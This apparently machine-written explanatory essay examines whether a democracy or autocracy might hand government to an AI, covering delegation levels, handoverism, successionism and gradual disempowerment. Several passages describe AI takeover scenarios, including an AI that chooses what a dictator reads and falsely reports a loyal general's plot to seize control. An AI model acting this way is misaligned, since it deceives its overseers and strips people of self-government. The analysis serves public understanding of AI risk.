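# Would a democracy or an autocracy hand government to an AI, and what would replace it?

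## What it would mean for an AI to govern

Government by artificial intelligence (AI) would mean that a computer system, rather than people, makes the decisions that bind everyone in a country, such as who pays which tax, who goes to prison and whom the army fights. No country has such a government, though many public offices let software settle small matters. As AI systems grow more capable, some writers now ask whether a society might let one run the whole state. A democracy might do so because it quarrels and stalls, or an autocracy because its ruler hears mostly what subordinates dare to say. There is no direct precedent to show whether such failings would lead either kind of society to hand government to an AI, or what form of rule would follow.

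The idea of an AI governing used to appear mainly in novels. Bareis and Ackerl note that the wider argument about AI escaping human control has moved from expert circles and science fiction to the front of public debate, and in November 2026 the heads of leading AI companies discussed AI rule by name. On 25 November the news site Axios reported that executives at other companies were pushing back against a view it described as common inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that humanity should cede some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was "absurd to suggest" he believed this, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes at length. Five days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published *People must remain in control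 of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, had also rejected a "handover" of society to AI, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports.

Every executive disowns this idea, but Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, offers a reason why it is still a live issue. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his own views and not the company's, he imagines a firm whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can, even people with AI help. Human managers then only slow the firm down, so they and the owners give up control. Once enough firms do the same, people lose their leading place in the economy, and increasingly in politics, without anyone having chosen that result. Ball thinks much of the industry privately expects this, not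 because people think it good but "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", as he told a Harvard audience in October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He says he mostly picks the view up from whispers and implication. His account is some evidence of the industry's mood, but very little evidence of what a government would do.

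### Forms of government, and where an AI fits

In a democracy, citizens choose their government in competitive elections and can vote it out. In an autocracy, one person or a small group holds power, and everyone else lacks a regular, peaceful way to remove them. Technocracy is rule by experts who hold office for their competence rather than through election. Many democracies contain a limited form of it, such as a central bank that sets interest rates. Epistocracy gives more political power to people judged to know more, for instance through extra votes for those who pass an exam, so unlike technocracy it can keep elections.

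Algocracy is rule by algorithm, in which software makes or determines public decisions. The sociologist A. Aneesh developed the concept in his 2006 book *Virtual Migration*, which contrasts it with bureaucracy, which steers people through legal rules, and the market, which steers them through prices. Under a bureaucracy, a clerk can bend a rule for someone whose papers are out of order, but when an online form rejects an application, the applicant has nobody to ask for an exception.

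An algocracy can exist within a democracy or an autocracy. Software can run the benefits office while a parliament that answers to voters, or a dictator, still governs. Full AI rule begins only when the software takes over the role of the parliament or dictator.

Most arguments for going that far assume a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including governing. They also assume that the AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the aims and respects the limits it was meant to have. Even a skilled and aligned AI might lack legitimacy, the right to rule (the word can also mean the public's belief that a ruler has that right). Amodei raises this kind of objection, arguing that a society should not give up self-determination even if an AI would govern faster or better.

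### A ladder of delegation

Delegation means giving another body authority to decide on one's behalf, and people already delegate a good deal to machines. Amodei complains that his critics conflate an AI that governs the world with one that drives a car or writes a piece of software from start to finish. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the Axios wording in *Being Against Handoverism*, saying that the coding assistant open on his own computer already holds "some decision-making power". It helps to sort delegation by what the AI controls.

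1. The AI advises. The US Department of Homeland Security ran software named ATLAS over more than 16.5 million records of naturalised Americans, and it flagged about 124,000 of them for officers to review. The officers decide what happens next.
2. The AI decides individual cases. Albania's government announced a role of this sort in 2025 for its AI minister, which was to judge bids for public contracts.
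3. The AI writes rules. The publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed in 2013 that laws should state goals and that officials should treat the detailed regulations underneath as code, to update constantly. An AI that did the updating, say by resetting emission limits every month to meet a target in the statute, would be writing rules.
4. The AI commands the police and the army. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes military AIs that answer to no president or general and are loyal to democracy itself.
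5. The AI controls whether anyone can withdraw its authority. In the most far-reaching of the five forms of AI rule that Alexander sketches, people who have satisfied themselves that a godlike AI is aligned tell it to "arrange the world as you see fit", a line that Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes with alarm. Whether people keep a veto is then up to the AI.

An AI's advice, rulings on single cases and written rules all take effect through people. An officer can ignore the flag, a court can cancel the contract, a legislature can repeal the emission limit, and the police will follow the court or the legislature rather than the software. If an AI controls the use of force, people lose this check, because the AI itself would have to enforce the reversal. Alexander gives the example of a would-be tyrant in a democracy, who needs workers for the economy and soldiers for the army,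 and who fails because both can refuse. If AI replaces the workers and soldiers, refusing to work or fight would do little to stop him.

Alexander considers the obvious fixes and finds most of them inadequate. If the president, the Speaker of the House and the joint chiefs of staff all had to approve every order to the military AIs, those few people could agree to rule as an oligarchy. He can imagine a system in which 51% of voters must approve each order with private cryptographic keys, but he doubts anyone will build it. The remaining option is AI soldiers with democratic values of their own. He grants that this is already a form of handing over government, but thinks it is not fundamentally different from today's reliance on the loyalty of human soldiers, "just more final".

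The comparison with human soldiers slightly understates the risk from AI ones. A plotter has to win over many human soldiers, who have separate consciences and come from different places. AI soldiers might well run on copies of a single model, in which case one flaw or tampered instruction would affect all of them at once. Andrea Miotti points to a further consequence in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*: the international security order assumes that humans control the most dangerous weapons and make the decision to kill.

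Delegation is revocable when those who granted it can still withdraw it in practice, not only in law. This is separate from control of force, since an AI could in principle command an army and still stand down when a parliament dismissed it. A passage from the OpenAI essay, reproduced in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, warns that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". A parliament that cannot follow what its AI is doing has no good way to tell when to dismiss it, even if the constitution allows it to. *Keep the Future Human* distinguishes obedient AI, which takes direction, from "sovereign" AI, which serves humanity broadly on its own judgement, and expects sovereign systems to be less predictable.

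The boundary is less clear in practice. A benefits office that has dismissed its caseworkers cannot easily take back decisions on individual cases, even though the software that makes them commands no one. The LessWrong essay *On visions of a good future for humanity* raises the possibility that loss of control would be partial and voluntary at first, and only later become permanent and coercive. Ordinary administrative delegation can therefore become irreversible, depending on whether there are still people who could do the work and the will to use them.

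### Handover, successionism and seizure

Handover means giving AI lasting control over society's direction, in the belief that this serves human interests. Alexander separates this belief, which he and others call handoverism, from successionism, the view that AIs should take over even if they kill people or trample on what people want. His case for handover rests on a liberal idea of the state as a service that provides order, coordination and redistribution. If robots collected rubbish more safely than people do, cities would let them, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. Successionists reason from a different starting point, and Teslo cites an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis in which humanity is a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the real system. Evidence that AI rule made people miserable would therefore destroy the argument for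 handover but would not change a committed successionist's mind.

Some positions fall in between. Forethought, a research organisation that uses the older word "handoff", has published an argument that the future may contain billions of times more sentient beings than there are humans, and that the harm of disenfranchising people is hard to weigh against stakes of that size. The piece also suggests a bargain in which present-day values govern our own region of space while distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. This position is not hostile to humans, but it counts their interests as one part of a larger total, so a reader who accepted handover because it was good for people would have reason to examine it more closely.

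Critics and supporters also don't always have the same thing in mind. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines handoverism as giving an all-powerful AI ultimate control over the future of the species. Alexander's mildest form keeps elected human leaders and changes only the loyalties of the army. Williams repeats Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of people working on AI safety favour handover, but it is not obvious which version they would favour. Teslo had also lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published her essay.

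In a seizure of power, unlike a handover, nobody with the right to grant authority grants it. An AI might take control against its makers' wishes, or a few people might use AI to take control for themselves. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman named both dangers in September 2026, saying that humans could lose the future to AI and that power could collect in one person or company. Supporters of handover cite the second danger in its favor, arguing that an army of AIs loyal to democracy would stop a president from staging a coup. Mowshowitz dislikes handover but thinks every alternative he knows of is worse or would soon collapse, except not building superintelligence at all.

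Control might also pass to AI without a grant or a coup. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that Altman told the *New York Times* this could happen by accident or by design. Ball's firm without managers is an example of it happening by accident.

### From cyberocracy to "handoverism"

RAND researcher David Ronfeldt wrote about "cyberocracy" in 1991, nearly two decades after Chile's Project Cybersyn tried to use computers to help manage an economy. He meant rule through the effective use of information. People would still rule, but networks would alert the officials who could fix a problem sooner. In 2008, he and Danielle Varda wrote that it was too early to say what form cyberocracy would take, and that it could produce new kinds of both democracy and totalitarianism. Aneesh's algocracy and O'Reilly's "algorithmic regulation" came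 from the same period, and both concerned software that applies or adjusts rules within a state that people run.

The newer vocabulary concerns who sets the direction. Alexander's essay appeared in the autumn of 2026 and Teslo's on 11 November. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley brought "handoverism" to a much larger audience five days after Teslo's essay. The Axios story followed, along with a detail, repeated in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, that a years-old Anthropic slide that came out in litigation described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Williams doubts Amodei's denial because of the company's past statements, while Mowshowitz reviewed Amodei's public record and found the denial consistent with it. The old slide is weak evidence of what the company intends now, and Amodei's denial, made in the week after the company's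 stock-market listing, is not conclusive either.

### AI in late 2026

No system in use is a superintelligence. The newest models in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, dated 19 November 2026, are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Neon. Ball credits frontier systems with finding critical security holes in the internet's core infrastructure that autumn. An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, with Claude's help, but nobody has verified the proof. Anthropic said in early November that it did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. Forecasts differ widely. Mowshowitz thinks AIs able to overthrow governments might arrive within a year if trends continue, but adds that they might not, while Wang writes flatly that superintelligence "is arriving".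 Newport rejects the prospect in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a July reply to Miotti, argues that no realistic understanding of the technology supports the fear of a runaway machine, and that AI is likelier to help against pandemics or asteroids than to destroy humanity. That last argument concerns whether AI will do good or harm, not how capable it will become. There is also no agreed measure of capability. OpenAI proposes to base its capability thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and which OpenAI calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ, but predicting text well would not show that a model could run a ministry.

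## Why a democracy or an autocracy might hand over decisions

A stalled democracy and a badly informed autocrat would have different reasons to hand decisions to an AI, and the autocrat would have far more to lose. Political scientists developed most of the relevant theories by studying how rulers treat courts, agencies and ministers, so applying them to an AI is an extrapolation.

### Gridlock and the next election

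In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis explains gridlock in terms of veto players, the people or bodies that must agree before a policy can change, such as a president, an upper house or a coalition partner. Each would accept some changes to the present law and reject others, so adding a veto player can make reform harder but never easier. If one party will fix the pension system only by raising taxes and another only by raising the retirement age, the old system stays, even if both think it is going bankrupt.

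Parties stuck in this way might prefer an AI's compromise to no reform. But they would first have to agree to let it decide, and each party would try to predict its decision. If the AI seemed likely to raise taxes, the party against higher taxes would block the delegation for the same reason it blocked the reform. Agreement is easier when nobody can predict who will gain, or when the deadlock has become so harmful that every party would accept a loss to end it.

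Tsebelis also concluded that veto players who can't agree have trouble overruling a court or an agency, so judges and officials have more freedom in a divided system. An AI already working inside an agency would benefit from that freedom too. Gridlock makes it hard for a democracy to vote for AI rule, but if an agency hands decisions to an AI without a vote, gridlock also makes that hard to reverse.

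In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, says that the US Congress is often gridlocked and has largely failed to pass meaningful rules on AI. The European Union has passed an AI Act, but it takes many months or years to pass such laws because it consults so many interested groups. Davidson thinks this broad consultation is good and worries about it only because events may speed up. His examples show that legislatures are slow to regulate AI, but not that legislators would let an AI legislate for them.

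Elections can also discourage long-term planning. A government that builds flood defences pays for them now, but the benefit may come twenty years later under a different government. Politicians sometimes respond by limiting their own power, as they did when they made central banks independent, and instructing an AI to plan thirty years ahead would extend the same idea. Yet a leader who thinks only of the next election has little reason to set up such a planner, since it would start making unpopular decisions at once. She also has little reason to worry that the arrangement might prove permanent, because somebody else will be in office by then. Short horizons therefore discourage careful long-term delegation while making careless delegation more likely.

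### Neutral bodies as insurance

A politician who might lose the next election has another motive for giving power away. J. Mark Ramseyer described it in a 1994 article on why some governments tolerate independent courts. A governing party that leaves judges alone loses the chance to use them against its opponents. But if it expects to be in opposition one day, independent judges will protect it from the next government. Ramseyer concluded that politicians keep courts independent when they expect elections to continue and don't expect to win all of them. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party governed without a break from 1955 to 1993, so it had little need of this protection. In his account, it used its influence over judges' careers to keep them in line.

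Tom Ginsburg applied the idea to new constitutions in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003). In Taiwan, where one party dominated the transition to democracy, the constitutional court started out weak. In South Korea no party could be confident of winning, and the drafters created a strong court.

An AI might seem like better insurance than a court to a party that expects to lose power. Judges retire and the next government picks their replacements, while an AI could go on applying the same instructions. This works only if the next government can't rewrite those instructions, and a system that no government can rewrite is close to irreversible. A party that expects to lose also usually hopes to come back, and an AI that governed permanently would shut it out along with its rivals. Under the insurance theory, parties therefore have a reason to accept an AI that draws electoral boundaries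 or audits spending within fixed limits, but little reason to accept a full handover unless they think they will never win again.

### What a dictator cannot find out

An autocrat has less trouble with vetoes than a democratic government does, but more trouble getting reliable information. Ronald Wintrobe's *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998) calls this the dictator's dilemma: the more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn about what they think and what is going wrong. People have a reason to keep bad news to themselves, and secret opponents act like supporters. The ruler can use jobs and contracts to buy loyalty, but he can't be sure that the people who receive them are loyal.

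*The Dictator Dilemma* (2023) models this distortion mathematically. Its historical data is the gap between Soviet estimates and low Western ones, which is a rough measure because the Western figures were estimates too. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) gives a more direct example. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, China built an internet system for reporting diseases. When a similar illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials didn't use the system. They punished the doctor who had raised the alarm and kept reporting "no new cases" until important local political meetings were over. Beijing had the technology to learn about the outbreak, but the officials who would have entered the data had reason to withhold it.

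Autocrats know the problem and try to get around it. Farrell (2023) notes in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* that some run opinion polls that only officials may read, or set up petition systems. They want to know what the public thinks without letting people find out how many others agree with them. If they fail, a small protest can grow into a general one with little warning, as happened in East Germany and Tunisia. A ruler in this position might well want an AI that had no career to protect and told him the truth.

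### Loyal ministers and competent ones

Fear also affects whom the ruler appoints. In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argue that a competent minister is dangerous because he is better at judging which plots will succeed. A mediocre minister can't tell, so staying loyal is safer for him. Dictators therefore give up some competence to get loyalty, and the weakest dictators give up the most.

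*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* describes a similar choice as part of a cycle. Repression reduces the immediate threat to the ruler but raises the stakes of losing power later. He then puts more weight on loyalty and less on competence, which makes a serious mistake more likely. Even in a regime with well-developed institutions, a rational ruler can end up badly informed this way. The invasion fits this account because Putin seems to have misjudged both Ukrainian morale and the strength of his own army, as Farrell and colleagues observe. But a single war can't show that the cycle caused the mistake, and elected leaders have also started wars on bad information.

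AI seems to offer a way out of this choice. Davidson told Gultasli that developers could program AI systems for "complete obedience", which would let one leader command an enormous workforce that never refuses an order. If that worked, the workforce would be both competent and loyal, but the leader would still rule, so the result would be a stronger dictatorship rather than rule by an AI.

An autocrat can't check for himself that an AI is obedient. He would depend on the engineers who built and maintained it, and they would become the subordinates he had most reason to fear. The AI would also be less safe than a mediocre minister, who would probably bungle a coup. Autocrats commonly split their security services and move their generals around to keep rival centres of power from forming, and an AI that ran every ministry would be one. An autocrat therefore has more reason to limit an AI as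 it becomes more useful to him.

### One ruler to capture, or many institutions

In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that dictatorships are far more vulnerable to an algorithmic takeover than democracies. An AI that learned to manipulate the US president might still face Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and campaign groups. In a centralised autocracy, it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". Harari's 2024 book *Nexus* calls dictators "the weakest spot in humanity’s anti-AI shield", according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book.

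Harari supports this by saying that Roman emperors and Soviet premiers didn't fall to democratic revolutions, but were always in danger of being overthrown by their subordinates or becoming their puppets. An AI that chose what a ruler read would be well placed to overthrow or control him too. It might report that a loyal general was plotting. The ruler would then dismiss the general and have one fewer person to tell him that the AI was wrong. This would be a seizure of power, not a handover, because the ruler would never knowingly agree to it.

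The argument is persuasive about personal dictatorships, but many autocracies have more than one person at the top. If a ruling party has a central committee and a separate army command, an AI would have to deceive several people. Paranoia might even help a ruler if it led him to have two competing AI systems check each other's reports. Rulers also have to worry about crowds, which brought down the governments of East Germany and Tunisia, and a ruler who fears them more than his own staff could decide that the AI is worth the risk.

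A democracy's many institutions also protect it less if they share a weakness. If the president's advisers, the judges' clerks and the newspapers all relied on the same AI model, an AI would still face every opponent on Harari's list, but they would all share that model's flaws, as an army of identical AI soldiers would. Harari also warns that bots could make large-scale democratic conversation impossible, and the experiments on AI persuasion are evidence about how likely that is. A democracy is safer than a dictatorship from an AI that needs to win over one leader, but it may not be safer from one that can win over the public.

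### Whether AI would cure the ruler's blindness

*Nexus* contrasts with Harari's earlier *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), which argued that AI could erase many of democracy's practical advantages. His central idea, quoted in Democracy Digest, is that democracy and dictatorship are "two different data-processing systems". Democracies spread information and decisions among many people, while dictatorships concentrate both. Concentration failed in the twentieth century because, as Harari says in the Spotmedia interview, Soviet officials at the centre couldn't analyse all the information that reached them. AI could analyse it, so central control might become an advantage.

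von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams*, reviews explanations for democracy's success and reaches a similar conclusion. Of all the advantages he considers, better information processing is "arguably the most likely to vanish" with large-scale automation. Machine learning benefits from having all the data in one place, and a ruler who doesn't care about privacy can put it there. But von Knebel's source for this step is Harari's 2018 essay, so the two works amount to one argument and not two.

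Farrell and colleagues reply that Harari has misdescribed the problem, because the Soviet planners lacked honest data as well as computing power, and faster computers don't stop frightened officials from lying. AI could make things worse by feeding the ruler's errors back to him. Suppose a government trains software on arrest records to find likely dissidents. The records reflect whom the police already suspected, so the software flags more people of the same kind, the police arrest them, and the new arrests seem to confirm the software's predictions. Democracies can fall into the same loop, but there the people it harms can protest or sue. In an autocracy, officials tend to share the biases in the software, and nobody can safely point them out.

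China's campaign against rural poverty is a milder example. Xi Jinping presented it as a success for big data and AI but later acknowledged flaws, including officials who had moved people from their rural homes into city flats to improve the figures. Some of those people fell back into poverty.

Farrell later described the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims". Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* provides better evidence by testing a narrower version of the idea. According to Farrell, Yang scored 10 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo with a sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company, and found that AI censors less accurately as repression increases, especially in a political crisis. People who are used to censorship avoid saying what they think, so the software has few examples of the speech it is supposed to catch. Adding more of the same data helped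 very little.

Accuracy did improve significantly when Yang added posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, where the government could not censor them. Farrell adds that such data have limits too, because what Chinese speakers say abroad differs from what people in China would say if nobody censored them. The shortage of honest data limits censorship software, but recognising a forbidden post is a much smaller task than working out what a population wants, and a government AI would have many sources besides social media.

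Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that even much better AI would leave the ruler with a choice between two kinds of error. Flagging people on weak evidence sweeps in innocent people and angers them, while requiring stronger evidence misses real opponents. In their example, software that is 99% accurate searches a million people for ten real threats. It finds nearly all ten but also flags 1% of everyone else, about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat.

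Anastasopoulos and Lian's arithmetic is right, but their conclusion that no improvement in the software could change the result is too strong. Software that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a million would produce about one false alarm in this example. Whether anyone can build it depends on whether opponents leave enough traces to distinguish them from everyone else. Anastasopoulos and Lian's stronger argument is that people change their behaviour once they know what the software looks for. They use coded language, leave their phones at home or talk in person.

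Officials can also corrupt the system itself by entering false data. In 2022, local officials in Henan province reportedly turned the COVID health codes of bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest. Anyone in Beijing who read those codes as health data would have wrongly concluded that the depositors were a COVID risk.

A superintelligence might escape some of these limits. It could estimate a province's output from satellite pictures and electricity use instead of the governor's report, and might notice if the governor's numbers were inconsistent. It would have more trouble learning what people privately thought, because they would have good reason to lie to it as long as they feared whoever received its reports. AI therefore seems more likely to help an autocrat learn about roads, harvests and factories than learn who would support him in a crisis.

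Whether a ruler hands decisions to an AI may depend more on what he believes it can do than on what it can do. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that leaders are tempted to mistake measurement for knowledge when output looks precise. An autocrat's ministers have the same reasons to praise his AI system as they have to flatter him, and their praise may lead him to overestimate what he would gain from giving it more power.

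### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple model puts some of these motives side by side. Every number in it is invented, so it can show how the reasons fit together but not how likely any government is to act on them. Suppose that a leader delegates to an AI if

G > r × s × V

where G is the leader's gain from delegating, r is the chance that the delegation turns out to be irreversible, s is the chance that the leader would otherwise have kept power, and V is the value of power to the leader. The three terms on the right are multiplied because delegation costs a leader power only if it can't be undone, and only if the leader would have stayed in office anyway. Let G be 5 in every case.

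| Leader | r | s | V | Expected cost | Delegates when G = 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected leader | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | Yes |
| Secure autocrat | 0.5 | 0.9 | 100 | 45 | No |
| Failing autocrat | 0.5 | 0.05 | 100 | 2.5 | Yes |

Power is worth more to the autocrats in this example because it protects their wealth and perhaps their lives. Their delegation is also harder to reverse, since no independent court or election could undo it. The secure autocrat would refuse even if the gain doubled to 10. He might delegate if he had an off-switch he trusted. If it cut r to 0.05, his expected loss would fall to 4.5, just below the original gain of 5. The failing autocrat delegates because he will probably lose power anyway. With the original numbers, an autocrat delegates once his chance of keeping power drops below 10%.

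The elected leader's result is less reassuring than it looks because her calculation doesn't include the risk that her citizens lose self-government for good. Even if the delegation were certain to be irreversible, her expected loss would rise only to 5, the same as her gain. Her expected loss is that small because she might lose the next election anyway.

She can't decide alone, and that protects them. Suppose five veto players must agree, each is 70% likely to do so, and they decide independently. The chance that all five agree is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. For an even chance of agreement, each would have to be about 87% likely to say yes. In practice they wouldn't decide independently. A war or a financial crisis could push all five the same way, and if they always made the same choice, the chance of agreement would rise to 70%.

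The same calculation applies to taking power back. If ending the delegation also needs all five players, each with a 70% chance of agreeing, there is a 17% chance that they all agree, so r would be about 0.83 rather than the 0.2 in the table. An expiry date would avoid this problem. The AI's authority would lapse unless all five voted to renew it, so gridlock would end the delegation.

The model leaves out a lot. It treats G as fixed, although the insurance theory implies that G rises when a leader expects to lose, because a neutral body is worth most to the side that is out of power. It assumes that the failing autocrat can act alone, but his generals and relatives may have informal vetoes and may prefer to replace him. It also assumes that leaders know r. A ruler who wrongly believes that the off-switch works will agree to a delegation he would otherwise have refused.

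### Advice that becomes the default

A government can also give up decisions without choosing to. At first, an official reads an AI's recommendation and makes up her own mind. If she follows the recommendation and it turns out badly, she can say she relied on the approved system, but if she overrides it and that turns out badly, she has only her own judgement to point to. She will therefore tend to override it less over time, even if its judgement is no better than hers. Her department may then decide it needs fewer reviewers, which leaves those who remain with less time for each case. She still has the legal authority to decide but rarely uses it.

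*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that American law is badly prepared for agencies to hand decisions to AI. Agencies increasingly rely on AI to write, interpret and carry out policy, but the rules on delegation, giving reasons and judicial review still assume that a human official made the decision. The paper proposes treating some advanced AI systems as actors in society, alongside people, states and companies, because these systems have become "de facto centers of power". That description fits a system whose advice officials no longer question, but calling the software an actor can draw attention away from the people who bought it and could still switch it off.

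Surveillance in an autocracy can drift in the same way. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that a government can avoid many errors by having a person check every alert, but then alerts pile up and the system loses the speed that made it attractive. The easy solution is to stop checking, and a dictator can then come to depend on the system without having granted it any power. He would then be in much the same position as the one Harari describes.

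Drift is hard to measure. If officials override an AI in only 2% of cases, the advice may be excellent, or the officials may have stopped reading it. One test is to insert deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many the officials catch. Another is to switch the system off for a week and see whether the office can still do its work.

Davidson's preferred way to save democracy shows how the same thing could happen among national leaders. He suggested to Gultasli that Britain and Germany might each explain their political, military and economic limits to an AI, and that the two systems might then go through thousands of possible arms agreements and produce a proposal within a day. Human leaders would make the final decision. But they would have only days to judge a text that would otherwise have taken months to negotiate, and they wouldn't have heard anyone argue over the alternatives.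 They could reject it but might find it hard to say what they wanted instead. People would stay in charge only if someone outside the AI could explain what the proposal gave up and why.

### Pressure from rival states

Competition can push a government to delegate even if it would rather not. Davidson thinks technology may come to advance about ten times faster than it has historically, with political crises speeding up to match. A government that took a day to decide would then fall as far behind as one that took ten days in the past. He doubts that European governments could respond in time if a crisis like Russia's invasion of Ukraine unfolded over a few weeks. Governments could concentrate power in a leader who can act quickly, but he considers that extremely dangerous and would rather build AI into democratic institutions so that they can keep up.

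In the model, a rival adds a potential loss to refusing. The secure autocrat in the table turned down a gain of 5 because he expected to lose 45. If he also expected to lose more than 40 by refusing, because a faster neighbour would defeat him, he would delegate. The neighbour may be making the same calculation about him, and both may hand over powers that each would have kept if it could have trusted the other to keep its own.

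There are early signs of competitive pressure in AI regulation. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues note that governments are loosening their rules on AI in the name of innovation and international competitiveness. US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in 2025 that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". But these rules govern how companies build AI, and a country can loosen them while still leaving every government decision to humans.

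von Knebel takes the argument about competition further. He suggests that democracies spread partly because they had practical advantages, such as motivated armies and educated workers, and that automation could remove those advantages. AI could also favour whoever has the fewest scruples about using it. On this view democracies might lose ground to autocracies without any of them choosing AI rule. He acknowledges that democracy is too recent to provide much data.

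The case for delegating under pressure is strongest where speed decides the outcome, as in missile defence or cyber attacks, and much weaker for most of what governments do. A parliament that takes two years to reform pensions gives no rival a military advantage, and a state could automate its air defences while leaving its courts and taxes alone. The danger is that the areas where speed matters most include the use of force, where delegation is hardest to reverse. Davidson's timetable is also uncertain. He estimates the chance of an AI-driven burst of progress within five years at around 50%.

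He wants democracies to prepare an agreement with China to slow or pause AI development, so that it is ready before a crisis makes it necessary. If such an agreement also limited what governments delegate to AI, each side would need a way to check that the other was complying. Inspectors can count data centres from the outside, but would find it much harder to tell whether a general still reads the AI's advice before approving it.

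## Lost bargaining power and the role of a basic income

Competition between states may push governments to rely on AI, but for centuries it also gave ordinary people some power over their rulers. A king at war needed soldiers, and taxpayers to feed and arm them, so both groups could win concessions. This bargaining power came from the state's need for people's work, taxes or military service. If AI supplied all three, a government could hand decisions to machines without asking the public, and the public would have little to withhold if it wanted to take those decisions back.

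The best-known proposal for supporting people in such an economy is a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, without a work requirement or means test. A large enough UBI could replace lost wages, but whether it could also make up for lost bargaining power depends on who pays it and whether they can stop paying.

### Why rulers gave poorer people the vote

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that nineteenth-century elites feared revolution, so they gave the vote to poorer people, who would predictably use it to tax them. The elites could have handed out money instead, but the poor would have expected the money to stop once the danger passed. The vote was a more believable promise because it let the poor set taxes in later years too.

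An example with invented numbers shows how their model works. Suppose a poor person has an income of 5 a year when the elite rules and shares nothing. With as much redistribution as the economy can bear, she would have 7. A revolution would give her 6 a year from then on, because it would take wealth from the rich but destroy much of it. She would revolt rather than accept 5, but she would prefer a democracy, which gives her 7 every year.

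The elite would rather pay her 7 only in years when a revolt is possible. Let q be the chance of that in any year, and suppose she values next year's income at 90% of this year's. When a revolt is possible, the elite's offer is worth the same to her as a steady yearly income of

7 − 0.9 × (1 − q) × 2

where 2 is what she loses in each quiet year. The offer beats the 6 she would get from a revolution only if q is above about 0.44. If revolts are rarely possible, the elite therefore has to extend the vote, and if they are often possible, it can keep buying people off. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state. They later corrected the proposition that contains this threshold, as *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes, so the logic matters more than the exact figure.

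The original model assumes that every revolution succeeds. An army of obedient AI soldiers would make that false. If a revolt would probably fail and was therefore worth less to the citizen than the 5 she already had, she wouldn't revolt even if the elite offered her nothing. The elite would then have no reason to give her money or the vote.

The historical record fits the theory reasonably well. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% by 1927. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands made democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany.

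But fear was probably not the only cause. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class also contributed, especially to votes for women. The University of Exeter's *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* reports that later research found states couldn't collect redistributive taxes before they extended the vote. If so, the elite never had the choice the model assumes between redistributing money and extending the vote. Reforms that rulers made for reasons other than fear would also depend less on who could win a revolution.

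### How AI could end the state's need for people

Revolt is an occasional threat, but a state needs workers and taxpayers every day. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need may do more than elections to keep governments responsive. A state that wants skilled workers builds schools, and one that wants a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Even a totalitarian ruler depends on human security officers, much as Alexander's would-be tyrant depends on soldiers.

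Their term "gradual disempowerment" describes what could happen if AI gradually removed the government's need for its people, without any AI seizing power. Companies would replace workers with AI because their competitors were doing so. The government would collect less tax from wages and come to depend on taxes from AI profits. It would then gain less from educating people and lose less by ignoring them. If it also automated its police, protesters could no longer hope that officers would side with them.

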